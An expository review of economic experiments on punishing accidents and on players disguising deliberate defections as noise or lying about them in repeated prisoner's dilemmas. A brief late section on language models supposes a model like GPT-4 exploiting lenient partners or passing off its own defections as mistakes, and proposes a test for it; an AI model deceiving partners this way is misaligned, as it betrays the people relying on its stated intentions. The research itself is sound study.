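People can also choose not to know about the harm they cause, as many dictators did when the recipient's payoffs were hidden. *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) tests whether this ignorance protects them from punishment. In its version of the game, a third person saw what the dictator had done and what each player received, and could punish the dictator.

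When the outcome was unfair, third parties punished dictators less if they had not looked than if they had looked and gone ahead. When the outcome was fair, they punished dictators more if they had not looked. Bartling and colleagues find that this pattern fits theories in which people care whether the recipient's chances are fair as well as whether the result is. A dictator who acts without looking leaves the recipient some chance of a fair result, which is better than knowingly imposing an unfair one but worse than ensuring a fair one.

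Whether ignorance pays therefore depends on how often it does harm. Suppose a dictator will take the selfish option regardless and is only deciding whether to look first. Let u be the probability that the outcome is unfair, s the punishment that ignorance saves in that case, and f the extra punishment it brings when the outcome is fair. Staying ignorant reduces the expected punishment only if:

us > (1 − u)f

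If unfair and fair outcomes are equally likely, the reduction in punishment has to be larger than the extra punishment. If only one outcome in five is unfair, it has to be more than four times as large. Wilful ignorance is therefore a better excuse for people whose carelessness hurts others more often. This holds only if onlookers can tell who chose not to look, because otherwise they have no basis for adding the extra punishment.

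The punisher in this experiment was an onlooker. A recipient who has just lost money might care less about what the dictator knew.

### Punishing accidents that nobody disputes

In all the experiments above, the harmed party or onlooker has some reason for doubt. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) removed that doubt in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*. One player, the allocator, divided $10 by choosing one of three dice. On the selfish die, four of the six faces gave the allocator all $10, one split the money equally and one gave everything to the other player, the responder. The fair die usually produced an equal split, and the third die usually gave everything away. Any die could produce any result, but the responder knew which die the allocator had picked, and so could tell that a selfish result from the fair die was an accident.

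Responders could add or subtract up to $9 from the allocator's payoff at no cost to themselves. Before learning what had happened, they stated a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out only one response in ten, so allocators had little reason to fear punishment for being selfish. Thirty pairs played this game. Another 30 pairs played a version in which the allocator had to roll a die that made all three results equally likely. In a third version, 30 allocators chose the division directly.

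Results mattered much more than intentions. On average, responders gave the allocator $4.29 less after a selfish result than after a fair one, but only $1.47 less for picking the selfish die instead of the fair one. By these estimates, an allocator who meant to be fair but was unlucky received $2.82 less from responders than one who meant to be selfish but rolled an equal split. Of the 30 responders, 11 considered only the result, 14 considered both the result and the choice of die, and none considered only the choice of die. The other five gave $9 in every case.

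Confusion about the dice probably does not explain this. When asked to guess which die the allocator would pick, 28 of the 30 responders justified their guess by citing the die's most likely result. The 14 responders who took intentions into account still reacted strongly to accidents.

Dislike of unequal payoffs explains about half of the reaction to a selfish result. When chance alone decided the division, responders still gave the allocator $2.17 less after a selfish result than after a fair one. The gap grew by another $2.12 when the allocator had picked the die. Cushman and colleagues call this increase a control effect, meaning that people are held responsible for outcomes they had some control over, whether or not they intended them.

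When the allocator chose a selfish division directly, the response was $5.77 lower than for a fair one. Proof that the allocator had meant to be fair removed about a quarter of that penalty, or a little over a third in a statistical model that lets bad intentions count for more after a bad result. Proof that the allocator had no control over the division removed more than 60%. Lack of control was therefore a much better excuse than good intentions, though neither removed the whole penalty.

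Free punishment may have made responders harsher than they would be in a dispute where retaliation is expensive. In the ultimatum game, where punishing costs money, responders with a similar grievance almost never punished. The two games differ in several other ways, so the cost of punishing cannot be the whole explanation, but responders may be lenient as much because retaliating is expensive as because they believe the excuse.

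People may also treat accidents differently when they can walk away. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a similar dice game in which some responders could reward or punish the allocator and others could only keep the same partner or switch to a new one. The researchers predicted that decisions to leave would depend only on intentions, because intentions better predict what a partner will do next. The three experiments in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* give some reason to doubt that leaving and punishing differ this sharply. Players contributed to a common fund, accidents sometimes changed their contributions, and others could fine them or exclude them from the group. Punishment also depended more on what people actually contributed than on what they meant to contribute.

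### When innocent parties pay for other people's lies

Punishing accidents may be a sensible habit, even if it leads people to punish obvious ones by mistake, because accidents are rarely so obvious. Cushman and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. Punishment can teach a careless partner to take more care, provided the partner has some control. Judging by results also protects against people who fake good intentions. Neither reason applied in their experiment, where the players were anonymous, met once and could not deceive each other about the die. The researchers conjecture that people bring the habit from relationships in which it does make sense.

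In the hidden-sum game, such protection would require responders to reject at least 37.5% of €4 offers, the rate at which hiding is no better than an even split for a proposer with €20. Suppose they did, and every proposer with €20 then split the money equally. All the remaining €4 offers would come from fair proposers with €8, and three in eight of those proposers would get nothing, only to deter others from hiding. Each rejection would also lose the responder €4. Nobody who plays only once has a material reason to accept that loss, which helps explain why a plausible excuse works so well in this game. A responder who expected to meet the same proposers again would have more to gain from rejecting such offers, and could also judge the proposers by their past record.

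An honest party therefore cannot rely on being believed, or on escaping punishment if it is believed. Evidence that it meant well helps somewhat, and evidence that it could not control the event helps more. Preventing the accident avoids the problem.

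## Repeated-game experiments on exploiting lenient partners

Partners who meet repeatedly can retaliate, but they also learn about each other. When a player defects and their partner doesn't retaliate, the player knows a little more about what else that partner will tolerate. Repeated games therefore give people an opportunity to exploit leniency.

The most detailed evidence on whether players exploit lenient partners comes from Fudenberg and colleagues. Their 384 subjects played at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. For 278 of them, the computer reversed one move in eight, and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4, depending on the session. The other 106 played at a ratio of 4, with the computer reversing either one move in 16 or none. Subjects played with between 8 and 12 partners on average. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and subjects typically earned $22, including a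 $10 show-up fee.

### How much the players let pass

Subjects were often lenient, which gave their partners an opportunity to exploit them. With an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 or more, subjects whose partner defected after unbroken cooperation kept cooperating in 63% to 67% of cases. With no errors and a ratio of 4, they did so in only 42%.

Leniency was much rarer at a ratio of 1.5, where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. The working paper gives 17% for this treatment in the text and 29% in a table. The web appendix by Fudenberg and colleagues repeats the 29% and gives 30% for two other selections of the data, so 29% is probably correct.

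Many of the defections that subjects excused must have been deliberate. At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, subjects chose to cooperate in 76% of first rounds. By Bayes' rule, only about 31% of the first-round defections their partners saw were accidents. At an error rate of 1/16, first-round cooperation was 87%, and the share of accidents was again about 31% because deliberate defections became rarer along with errors. The similar share may help explain why leniency was no lower at 1/16 (77%) than at 1/8 (66%), a result that surprised the researchers.

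Most of this leniency was also predictable. The researchers estimated that 10% to 19% of subjects at ratios of 2 and above played some version of generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random and is hard to exploit. Between 43% and 57% played strategies that always excuse an isolated defection. The researchers also looked for players who stopped cooperating once the partner's share of defections passed some threshold. They found no significant number of them at any of the nine thresholds tested, although one subject reported switching when a partner's defections exceeded one in eight.

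### How the researchers inferred strategies

A strategy is a plan for every possible history, but a subject's choices reveal only the part of the plan used in the histories that came up. The researchers listed 20 candidate strategies, drawn from theory and from what subjects wrote about their own play. They then tested how well each strategy explained each subject's choices in the last four interactions, when most learning should have ended. They had records of the intended moves, so they knew which defections were deliberate, although the subjects' partners did not.

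Suppose a subject made n choices and a candidate strategy predicts k of them correctly. If people depart from their own strategy by mistake with probability m, the likelihood of that subject's choices under the strategy is:

(1 − m)ᵏ · mⁿ⁻ᵏ

With m at 10%, each additional correct prediction makes a strategy nine times as likely. If tit-for-two-tats predicts 30 of a subject's 32 choices and tit-for-tat predicts 26, tit-for-two-tats is about 6,600 times as likely to have produced them. The researchers searched for the mix of strategies and the value of m that made the choices of all subjects in a treatment most probable. Their estimates put m between about 9% and 12% in the treatments with an error rate of 1/8. These mental slips are in addition to the errors the computer imposed.

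When the researchers tested the method on simulated players, it recovered the correct share of each strategy. It can miss strategies used by fewer than 5% of people, which is a serious limitation when asking whether exploiters are rare. The results also depend on which candidate strategies are included. *It's Payback Time*, by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, reanalysed the same data with one more candidate, a relative of tit-for-tat that can be sustained in equilibrium, and found that most of the support for tit-for-tat shifted to it.

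### How many exploiters they found

Eight of the 20 strategies involve defection without provocation. The estimated percentages of subjects using them, with the lenient cooperative strategies for comparison, were:

| Strategy | b/c 1.5, error 1/8 | b/c 2, error 1/8 | b/c 2.5, error 1/8 | b/c 4, error 1/8 | b/c 4, error 1/16 | b/c 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 27 | 17 | 14 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
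| Cooperate once, then always defect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-tat | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect once, then a lenient strategy (four versions) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Lenient cooperative strategies | 17 | 60 | 58 | 61 | 79 | 40 |

False cooperators, who cooperate at first and then always defect, never exceeded 2%, and alternators were at most 1%. Among the strategies that open with a defection and then cooperate, only the one that continues with tit-for-tat was common, and only at a ratio of 1.5. Few partners were lenient at that ratio, so these players were probably more suspicious than exploitative, and seem to have waited for the other side to cooperate first.

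The estimated share of the strategies in the fifth row falls from 8% with no errors to 1% at an error rate of 1/8, although none of these shares differs reliably from zero. If noise led people to open with a defection and count on being excused, these strategies should be more common with errors than without.

Subjects' descriptions of their own play suggest that the table is incomplete. Fudenberg and colleagues reproduce about 120 answers from people in the noisy treatments. Six describe trying to pass off deliberate defections as errors, and about ten more describe occasional or late defections against a cooperative partner without mentioning errors. One subject would usually cooperate but "slip in a few B's" (defections), hoping they would look accidental. Another established a pattern of cooperation so that departures from it would look like errors. A third, in the treatment with an error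 rate of 1/16, defected about every fourth round, four times the error rate, and blamed the computer.

Six in 120 is 5%, right at the limit of what the estimates can detect. Answering was optional, so the true share could be higher or lower. More importantly, none of the 20 strategies describes this behaviour. The listed false cooperator cooperates in the first round and never again, whereas these subjects cooperated for several rounds, defected once and went back to cooperating.

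Someone who plays tit-for-two-tats but deliberately defects one extra time every eight rounds departs from it 12.5% of the time. The estimates would almost certainly classify this person as a lenient cooperator who makes slightly more mental slips than average. At a ratio of 4, the estimated rate of slips was about 5% without errors and about 9% at both positive error rates. Disguised defections could explain part of the increase, but so could confusion, since errors create more complicated histories. The slips also include unexpected cooperation, not only unexpected defection. A more direct measure would be how often subjects deliberately defected right after mutual cooperation, with and without errors.

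The low figures are therefore good evidence that few people opened with a defection, alternated, or defected for good after one friendly move. They are weaker evidence about occasional defections disguised as noise, which are the most skilful way to use noise as cover.

In a 2016 replication project, Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues and found a significant result in the same direction. This single replication makes the experiment more credible but cannot confirm the shares of rare strategies.

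### What exploitation would have earned

The researchers simulated how each strategy would have done against the mix of strategies that subjects actually used. The expected points per interaction were:

| Strategy | b/c 1.5 | b/c 2 | b/c 2.5 | b/c 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
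| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Grim that waits for three bad rounds | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-tat | 2.89 | 9.19 | 14.66 | 28.76 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |
| Defect once, then Grim that waits for three bad rounds | 2.34 | 9.54 | 14.83 | 28.92 |

At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting was the best reply. Tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much, and a player who always cooperated would have lost 1.25 points per interaction. At ratios of 2 and above, a lenient strategy did best among those people used, even though the estimates behind these payoffs had 14% to 23% of the population always defecting. Constant defection earned 23% less than the best cooperative strategy at a ratio of 2.5 and 29% less at a ratio of 4.

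Exploitation would have done slightly better. The best cooperative strategy earned 5.3% less than the best exploitative one at a ratio of 2, 0.9% less at 2.5 and 0.2% less at 4. These margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the payoffs, which depend on estimated strategy shares. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014), a later analysis of the same subjects, gives a standard error of 1.73 points for tit-for-two-tats at a ratio of 4, where exploitation was ahead by 0.06. The same errors affect all the strategies, so the comparison is more precise than that figure implies, but the ranking at the top is still doubtful.

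The margin shrank as cooperation became more valuable because the immediate gain from a defection stayed the same while players lost more points when a partner stopped cooperating. Opening with a defection saved a player 1.5 points on average at every ratio. At a ratio of 4, someone who did this before playing tit-for-two-tats finished only 0.06 points ahead of someone who played tit-for-two-tats from the start, having lost the other 1.44 points to later retaliation. The opening defection also lowered the partner's score by 6 points on average, a hundred times the exploiter's net gain.

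Errors can even protect a lenient partner. Suppose both players use a version of Grim that defects for good only after two consecutive bad rounds, at a ratio of 4. Without errors, one of them can defect in the first round at no risk and expect 50 points instead of 48. With an error rate of 1/8, the same defection lowers that player's expected total from 34.1 to 32.9, because there is a 23% chance that an error by either player makes the next round bad too, which would end cooperation permanently. At ratios of 2 and 2.5, cooperation is worth less, and defecting in the first round still raises the player's expected total slightly.

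### Whether noise produced more defectors

At a ratio of 4, the estimated share of subjects who always defected was 6% with no errors, 5% with an error rate of 1/16 and 21% with an error rate of 1/8. When the researchers used a shorter list of 11 strategies and also counted players who defect first and then play tit-for-tat, the shares were 16%, 11% and 23%. The difference between 16% and 23% was not statistically significant.

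Players' behavior probably did change at the higher error rate, but they do not seem to have been using noise as cover. A player who relied on being excused would stop defecting before the partner's patience ran out, and these players never stopped. They also earned far less than cooperators. One subject did write that anonymity and the chance of a changed move left "no incentive to be nice", which fits the idea that noise weakens a psychological restraint. The researchers' own explanation is that noise makes it hard for players to learn how much they could earn by cooperating, since someone who expects everyone to defect can attribute a partner's friendly moves to error.

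Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran noisy repeated games and found more cooperation when players could see what their partners had intended. Accidents still happened, but players could no longer pass off a deliberate defection as one. Some of the increase may have come from players who would otherwise have done so. But visible intentions also spare honest players from retaliation for accidents, which makes cooperation more rewarding for people who would never have disguised a defection. The increase alone cannot show how much each effect contributed.

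### Why so few people exploited their partners

Subjects had little to gain from exploiting lenient partners. Switching from the best cooperative strategy to the best exploitative one would have earned a subject about 2 cents over the whole session at a ratio of 4, and about 20 cents at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 2, a player lost 4 points from a single accident by the partner, eight times the average gain from exploiting someone for an entire interaction, so nobody could have detected the advantage from experience with a dozen partners.

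Subjects also missed much larger gains. Roughly a fifth of them always defected at a ratio of 4, which lost them about 8.6 points per interaction, or more than $3 over the session. Subjects generally learned slowly. They opened an interaction with cooperation 72% of the time if their previous partner had cooperated in the first round, compared with 65% if that partner had defected. At a ratio of 4, 16% of subjects defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they saw little of what they could have gained by cooperating. Since about a fifth of subjects missed a gain of more than $3, we don't need a special explanation for why most missed a gain of 2 cents.

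I think small gains and slow learning together explain most of the result at ratios of 2.5 and 4.

They explain less at a ratio of 2, where every exploitative strategy in the table beat every cooperative one, yet almost nobody used the exploitative strategies. The gains are also averages over all partners. Someone who knew that a particular partner played tit-for-two-tats could have earned considerably more, but subjects didn't know a new partner's strategy and had to risk a defection to find out.

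Short games may have made that risk unattractive. An average interaction lasted eight rounds, so a player who spent four rounds building trust had only about four left to use it. Some subjects planned to defect late, and one had noticed that interactions tended to last seven to ten rounds. This was a reasonable inference, because the game lengths happened to include unusually few short games. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that subjects became more likely to defect in later rounds as they gained experience.

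Longer games would give exploiters more rounds, but also give partners more time to respond. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with computer programs, some generous and some extortionate (designed to take more than an equal share of the gains from cooperation). According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the data, the games lasted 60 rounds and subjects did not know what kind of opponent they faced. After a round of mutual cooperation, the milder of the two extortionate programs defected about 14% of the time, close to the 1/8 error rate in the Harvard experiment.

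The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs. Subjects refused to cooperate fully with them, even though this reduced their own earnings. Nobody had told these subjects that moves might go wrong, so they had no reason to excuse the programs' defections as accidents. The experiment shows that people resist a partner who takes too much over a long game, but not how long they would have put up with it if an accident had been a plausible explanation.

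The remaining possible explanation is scruples, and Dreber and colleagues looked for them in several ways. After the repeated games, each subject divided $6 with a stranger recruited later, and 45% gave something. At ratios of 2 and above, those who gave were no more cooperative or lenient than those who kept everything, who were, if anything, slightly less likely to defect constantly. A large majority of subjects also rated their own long-run earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the partner, doing the right thing or avoiding upset.

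A dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain the rarity of exploitation either. In the version that Dreber and colleagues tested, each point a player falls behind the partner feels like a loss of 2 points, and each point the player gets ahead feels like a loss of 0.6. At a ratio of 4, this reduces the value of tit-for-two-tats from 29.7 points to 15.0, because lenient players often fall behind. Tit-for-tat drops only from 29.0 to 19.9. In all the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the strategy with the highest value on this measure opens with a defection, and subjects hardly ever used it. People with these preferences should have opened with defection more often than the subjects did.

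These tests concern generosity and fairness, but a disguised defection is also a small deception. Someone might keep the whole $6 and still dislike tricking a partner. The reluctance to lie in the die-rolling experiments may not apply here, because a disguised defection requires no false statement. One subject, who apparently lulled partners into a false sense of fair play, described the tactic and added "how barbaric".

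### A partner who always gives slightly less

The players at Harvard could only cooperate or defect. Where people can choose how much to give, a cheater can give a little less than the other side each time, as Trivers expected. *The robustness of the 'Raise-The-Stakes' strategy* (Van den Bergh and Dewitte, 2006, *Evolution and Human Behavior*) tested how 57 students responded to such a partner. In each round, a student received 10 coins and could donate any number of them, and the experimenters doubled each donation. The partner was secretly a computer program. One version gave six coins in the first round and then copied the student's previous donation. The cheating version also started with six but then gave one coin less than the student's previous donation.

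This would be profitable against a student who did not react. If the student gave six coins every round, the cheating program would earn 17 coins a round from the second round on, and the student would earn 14. An honest partner would earn 16 a round. Over ten rounds, the cheating program would collect 169 coins and an honest one 160.

The students' donations tended to rise from round to round with the matching program and fall with the cheating one. The cheating program, which steadily undercut the students' donations, earned about 131 coins on average, about a fifth less than the matching program's 165. The students who faced the cheating program earned about as much as it did.

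Each student played each program twice, once after a false warning that a server problem might prevent choices from being transmitted correctly. The computer never changed a choice. Donations followed a less generous trend after the warning, and the effect was about the same with both partners. The researchers had thought the warning might make students more tolerant of the cheating partner, since a low donation could now be a mistake. They measured the trend as the correlation between the round number and the donation, which shows how consistently donations rose or fell but not by how many coins.

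Van den Bergh and Dewitte interpret this as caution. Students who expected mistakes may have been less willing to risk coins on a partner whose behaviour they could not interpret. But after the warning, students could also donate less and expect their partner to blame the server. Either motive could have reduced donations, whether the partner was matching or cheating. Students may also have seen less point in sending coins that might not arrive.

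Warning students that only one side's choices might be misreported would help to separate these motives. If only the partner's choices could be misreported, students would have reason for caution but could not blame their own defections on error. In a second version, only the student's choices could be misreported, and the partner would know this. Students could then use error as an excuse while still seeing exactly what the partner had done. This version would also need to guarantee that the intended number of coins was paid, so that only the partner's information was unreliable.

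The two experiments' results on noise and leniency seem to conflict. Subjects at Harvard became more lenient when errors were possible, whereas the students in the other experiment became less generous. This may be partly because the cheating program undercut the students in every round, which no plausible error could explain. Van den Bergh and Dewitte suggest that occasional undercutting would be a fairer test. The Harvard subjects also knew the exact error rate and that a computer caused the errors, while the students had only a vague warning.

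The source of the errors also appears to matter. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2020), in *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, studied 214 people in Heidelberg whose only errors were their own slips in following a strategy. Players chose less lenient strategies in groups where people made more of these slips. More intelligent subjects were stricter in mixed groups than among themselves. Nobody had announced an error rate, so players had little basis for telling a confused partner from a selfish one. People may be lenient mainly when they know that accidents happen and roughly how often.

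If so, vague noise could damage cooperation without offering much cover for defection. Klapwijk and Van Lange argue in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* that generosity is valuable under noise because it communicates trust. Partners who respond to uncertainty by giving less may each mistake the other's caution for a lack of goodwill, even if neither is trying to cheat.

### Language models and other recent experiments

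Researchers have begun to run these games with language models as players. *Playing repeated games with large language models* reports an experiment in which GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To test whether GPT-4 could be led to forgive a partner's defection, the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, a method borrowed from research on people. GPT-4 then started cooperating again after a defection.

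A general remark about mistakes changed GPT-4's behaviour, even without evidence that its partner had made one. That could make such a model easy to exploit, but the test measured only how it responded to another player's defection, not whether it would defect more when its own defections could pass for mistakes. GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models of late 2026, so its behaviour is a poor guide to theirs.

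Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) had human subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with public signals that misreported each action with a fixed probability. They tested whether subjects use correlations between the signals to interpret them. If two signals tend to be wrong together, a player who knows that the signal about their own action was false has reason to doubt the signal about their partner's. It is harder to disguise defection as noise when playing against someone who reasons this way, but the experiment was not designed to measure how often players attempt it.

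An experiment on whether players target lenient partners would need partners whose leniency the player knows in advance. These could be two computer programs, one that excuses isolated defections and one that retaliates against each of them. The player, either a person or a language model, would play against each program with and without errors, at the same average payoffs. Defecting more against the lenient program even without errors would show a willingness to exploit leniency. If the player defected against it still more when errors were possible, the increase would show how much the cover added, provided the programs' responses stayed the same.

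## Repeated-game experiments on false claims of accident

In the noisy games at Harvard, players could not communicate, so a player who defected on purpose could only hope that the partner would blame the computer. Outside the laboratory, rivals can claim that a breach was an accident, whether or not it was. The claim helps an honest player only if partners have reason to believe it.

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, measured how often such claims were true. Their 312 participants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in Nottingham, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5 or 2. As in the main Harvard treatments, there was a 7/8 chance of another round, and the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. About half of the participants had to send a message with every move, stating whether they had chosen to cooperate or defect. The computer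 never changed these messages. Players saw their partner's message and final move together, after making their own choice, so a message could influence only later rounds. If the final move was a defection but the message claimed cooperation, either the computer had reversed the partner's move or the partner had lied.

### How many of the claims were true

Most messages were honest, matching the sender's choice 78% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 68% at a ratio of 1.5. Yet when players saw a defection with a claim of cooperation, the defection was a real accident in only 24% of cases at a ratio of 2 and 8% at a ratio of 1.5.

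| Choice and message | b/c 1.5 | b/c 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated and said so | 20% | 44% |
| Defected and said so | 48% | 34% |
| Message did not match the choice | 32% | 22% |

Nearly all the messages in the last row came from players who defected and claimed to have cooperated. Bayes' rule gives roughly the reported share of accidents among defections that came with a claim of cooperation. Out of 1,000 choices at a ratio of 2, about 440 are honest cooperation, and the computer turns 55 of those into defections. About 220 more are defections with a false message, and the computer leaves about 190 of those unchanged. A partner therefore sees roughly 245 defections with a claim of cooperation, of which 55, or 22%, are accidents. The reported figure is 24%, and the small difference probably comes from rounding and from chance in how often the computer intervened. The same calculation for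 a ratio of 1.5 gives 8%.

The overall honesty rate is misleading because it includes players who admitted to defecting and honest cooperators whose moves went through, and neither group was making an excuse. Accidents are rare and deliberate defections usually succeed, so a fairly small number of liars can produce most of the suspicious cases. At a ratio of 2, players lied about 39% of their defections. They would have had to lie about fewer than 11% for an excuse to be true more often than not.

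The claims still carried some information. Based on the defection alone, the chance that it was an accident was about 10% at a ratio of 2 and 4% at a ratio of 1.5. A claim of cooperation roughly doubled that chance. An admission of defection was more informative, because hardly anyone who had chosen to cooperate said they had defected.

Nearly all participants sent a false message at least once during the session (98% at a ratio of 1.5 and 92% at a ratio of 2), though most lied no more than 30% of the time. Lying was most common the first time a player defected against a partner. About half of these first defections came with a false message (51% at the lower ratio and 55% at the higher one), compared with about 40% of all defections. Arechar and colleagues suggest that many later defections were punishments, which players may have wanted their partners to recognize. Consistent with this,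 defectors became more honest over the course of an interaction mainly when the partner had just admitted to defecting.

### Why the second excuse fails

Partners were suspicious of the excuse but did not ignore it. When a defection came with a claim of cooperation, they cooperated in the next round, and said so, 33% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 14% at a ratio of 1.5. When a cooperative move came with a matching message, they did so 71% and 53% of the time, respectively.

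Much depended on what had happened in the round before:

| Partner's last two rounds | Cooperation at b/c 1.5 | Cooperation at b/c 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean round, then a defection with an excuse | 31% | 52% |
| Clean round, then an admitted defection | 14% | 29% |
| Two defections in a row, each with an excuse | 7% | 16% |

In the first two rows, claiming an accident after a clean round, instead of admitting the defection, was associated with 23 percentage points more cooperation at a ratio of 2. That difference would be worth about 0.7 points to a defector in the next round, and the lie itself loses the defector no points. The comparison is an imperfect measure of the message's effect because players who admitted defecting and players who made excuses may have had different histories with their partners.

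A simplified example shows why one clean round matters so much. Suppose two thirds of the partners who claim to cooperate always mean it, and the other third always choose to defect and lie about it. If a partner who claims to cooperate defects in the first round, the chance that they are honest falls from 67% to 22%. After a second defection with the same excuse, it falls to 4%. But if the partner starts with a clean round and then defects once with an excuse, the chance is still 67%, because the clean round offsets the defection. Real players were less consistent, but their responses followed the same pattern.

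The example also points to a weakness, since a player who plans to defect can cooperate first to make the excuse more believable, as some of the Harvard subjects reported doing. But the player cannot use the excuse repeatedly without cooperating in between, and gives up some of the gain with each round of cooperation.

Honest participants seem to have been easier to persuade. At a ratio of 2, those who usually opened with honest cooperation kept cooperating 60% of the time after a partner defected in the first round and claimed it was an accident, compared with 48% for everyone else. When the partner admitted the defection, the two groups were about equally lenient, at 35% and 36%. The honest cooperators were therefore more lenient only towards partners who claimed an accident, which makes them the natural targets for false claims.

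### Why the value of the relationship matters

Allowing messages had different effects at the two ratios. When cooperation was worth twice its cost, messages raised first-round cooperation from 47% to 60% and overall cooperation from 33% to 44%. When it was worth 1.5 times its cost, first-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28% and overall cooperation from 25% to 21%. Neither fall was statistically significant at the 5% level, so messages appear not to have helped at the lower ratio and may have done harm.

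Defectors admitted to about 60% of their defections at both ratios, so they were no more honest when the relationship was worth more. Excuses were more often true at a ratio of 2 because more people were cooperating, which meant more real accidents and fewer deliberate defections to lie about. If defectors go on lying 39% of the time, an excuse is more likely to be true than false only when partners intend to cooperate in at least 73% of rounds. Without any message, they must intend to cooperate in at least 87.5% of rounds for a defection to be more likely accidental than deliberate. In Nottingham, they intended to cooperate in at most 44%. Subjects at Harvard had cooperated more under the same rules, and Arechar and colleagues think the difference comes from the participants or from the sequence of game lengths. The 24% is therefore specific to this group of players, and excuses would be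 more believable in a more cooperative group.

The value of the relationship also determined whether lying paid. The researchers estimated which strategies the participants were using and how much their users earned:

| Strategy | Share, b/c 1.5 | Points per round, b/c 1.5 | Share, b/c 2 | Points per round, b/c 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect and claim cooperation | 20% | 0.39 | 6% | 0.99 |
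| Always defect and admit it | 41% | 0.26 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Tit-for-tat, disguising retaliation as an accident | 6% | 0.34 | 17% | 1.01 |
| Excuse one claimed accident but punish an admission at once | 18% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Excuse any single defection, whatever the message | 16% | 0.21 | 25% | 0.94 |

Habitual liars earned more than anyone else at a ratio of 1.5 and about as much as cooperators at a ratio of 2. These averages depend on which partners people happened to meet, so the researchers also simulated each strategy against the whole estimated population. In the simulations, habitual liars earned 0.49 points a round at a ratio of 1.5, while no cooperative strategy earned more than 0.19. At a ratio of 2, the liars earned 1.09 and the three cooperative strategies earned between 1.10 and 1.14.

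Lying clearly earned more than open defection at both ratios, yet most constant defectors admitted to defecting. They may have disliked lying, or not learned that it earned more. The players in the third row used noise as cover differently, by retaliating against a defection and then claiming that the retaliation was an accident, presumably hoping to punish the partner without starting a feud.

The estimates are rough because between 26% and 30% of choices did not fit the strategy assigned to the player, so each row probably stands for a family of similar strategies. They still differ in one important way from the results at Harvard, where the researchers found very few players who used leniency to exploit their partners. When players could make excuses, a fifth of them at the lower ratio defected constantly while claiming to cooperate. The messages cost nothing to send and let these players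 disguise their defection, but many might have defected constantly anyway, since 63% of players did so at this ratio when there were no messages.

### When partners can see the intention

A message is only a claim about intentions. Rand and colleagues tested what happens when players see the real intention. The computer still reversed one move in eight, but it showed each player both the move that the partner had chosen and the one that took effect. Cooperation over the last four interactions of each session was:

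| | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| b/c 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Visible intentions brought cooperation back to roughly the level seen without errors. The contrast with messages was sharpest at a ratio of 1.5, where seeing intentions nearly doubled cooperation and hearing claims about them did not increase it. Theory predicts this difference. Players who can see intentions can ignore accidents and punish only deliberate defections, which makes cooperation an equilibrium even at this low ratio, while free messages that may be false do not make it one.

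Players also relied on a partner's intention far more than on a partner's message. When a partner's intention and final move differed, players' next move matched the intention 82% of the time. In Nottingham, when a partner's message and final move differed, players followed the message only 34% of the time. This caution was reasonable because many of the messages were false. The two experiments used different participants and partly different payoffs, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

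At a ratio of 1.5, about 15% of players used a strategy that counted accidental defections against the partner, even though they could see that the partner had meant to cooperate. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked falling behind, or may have worried that the partner would expect retaliation for the accident and start defecting first. The second explanation implies that a player who defects by accident needs to know that the partner believes it was an accident. At a ratio of 4, by contrast, about 19% of players forgave a partner who had tried to defect and failed.

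Players also had less need for leniency when they could see their partner's intentions. At a ratio of 4, players whose partner defected after unbroken cooperation kept cooperating 66% of the time when intentions were hidden and 55% when they could see that the defection was deliberate. The drop is modest, so uncertainty about intent was not the only reason for leniency, and some players were willing to overlook a defection they knew was deliberate.

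### Excuses in open conversation

In the Nottingham games with messages, players had to send one of two fixed statements with every move, so a defector had to either confess or lie. People who can choose their words, or say nothing, may behave differently. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) let some of their 458 participants in Konstanz chat freely during a noisy repeated game. Each player received a signal of whether the partner had cooperated or defected. The signal was wrong 10% of the time, and a signal of defection reduced the receiver's payoff. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal they received, so someone who had cooperated could be under suspicion without realizing it.

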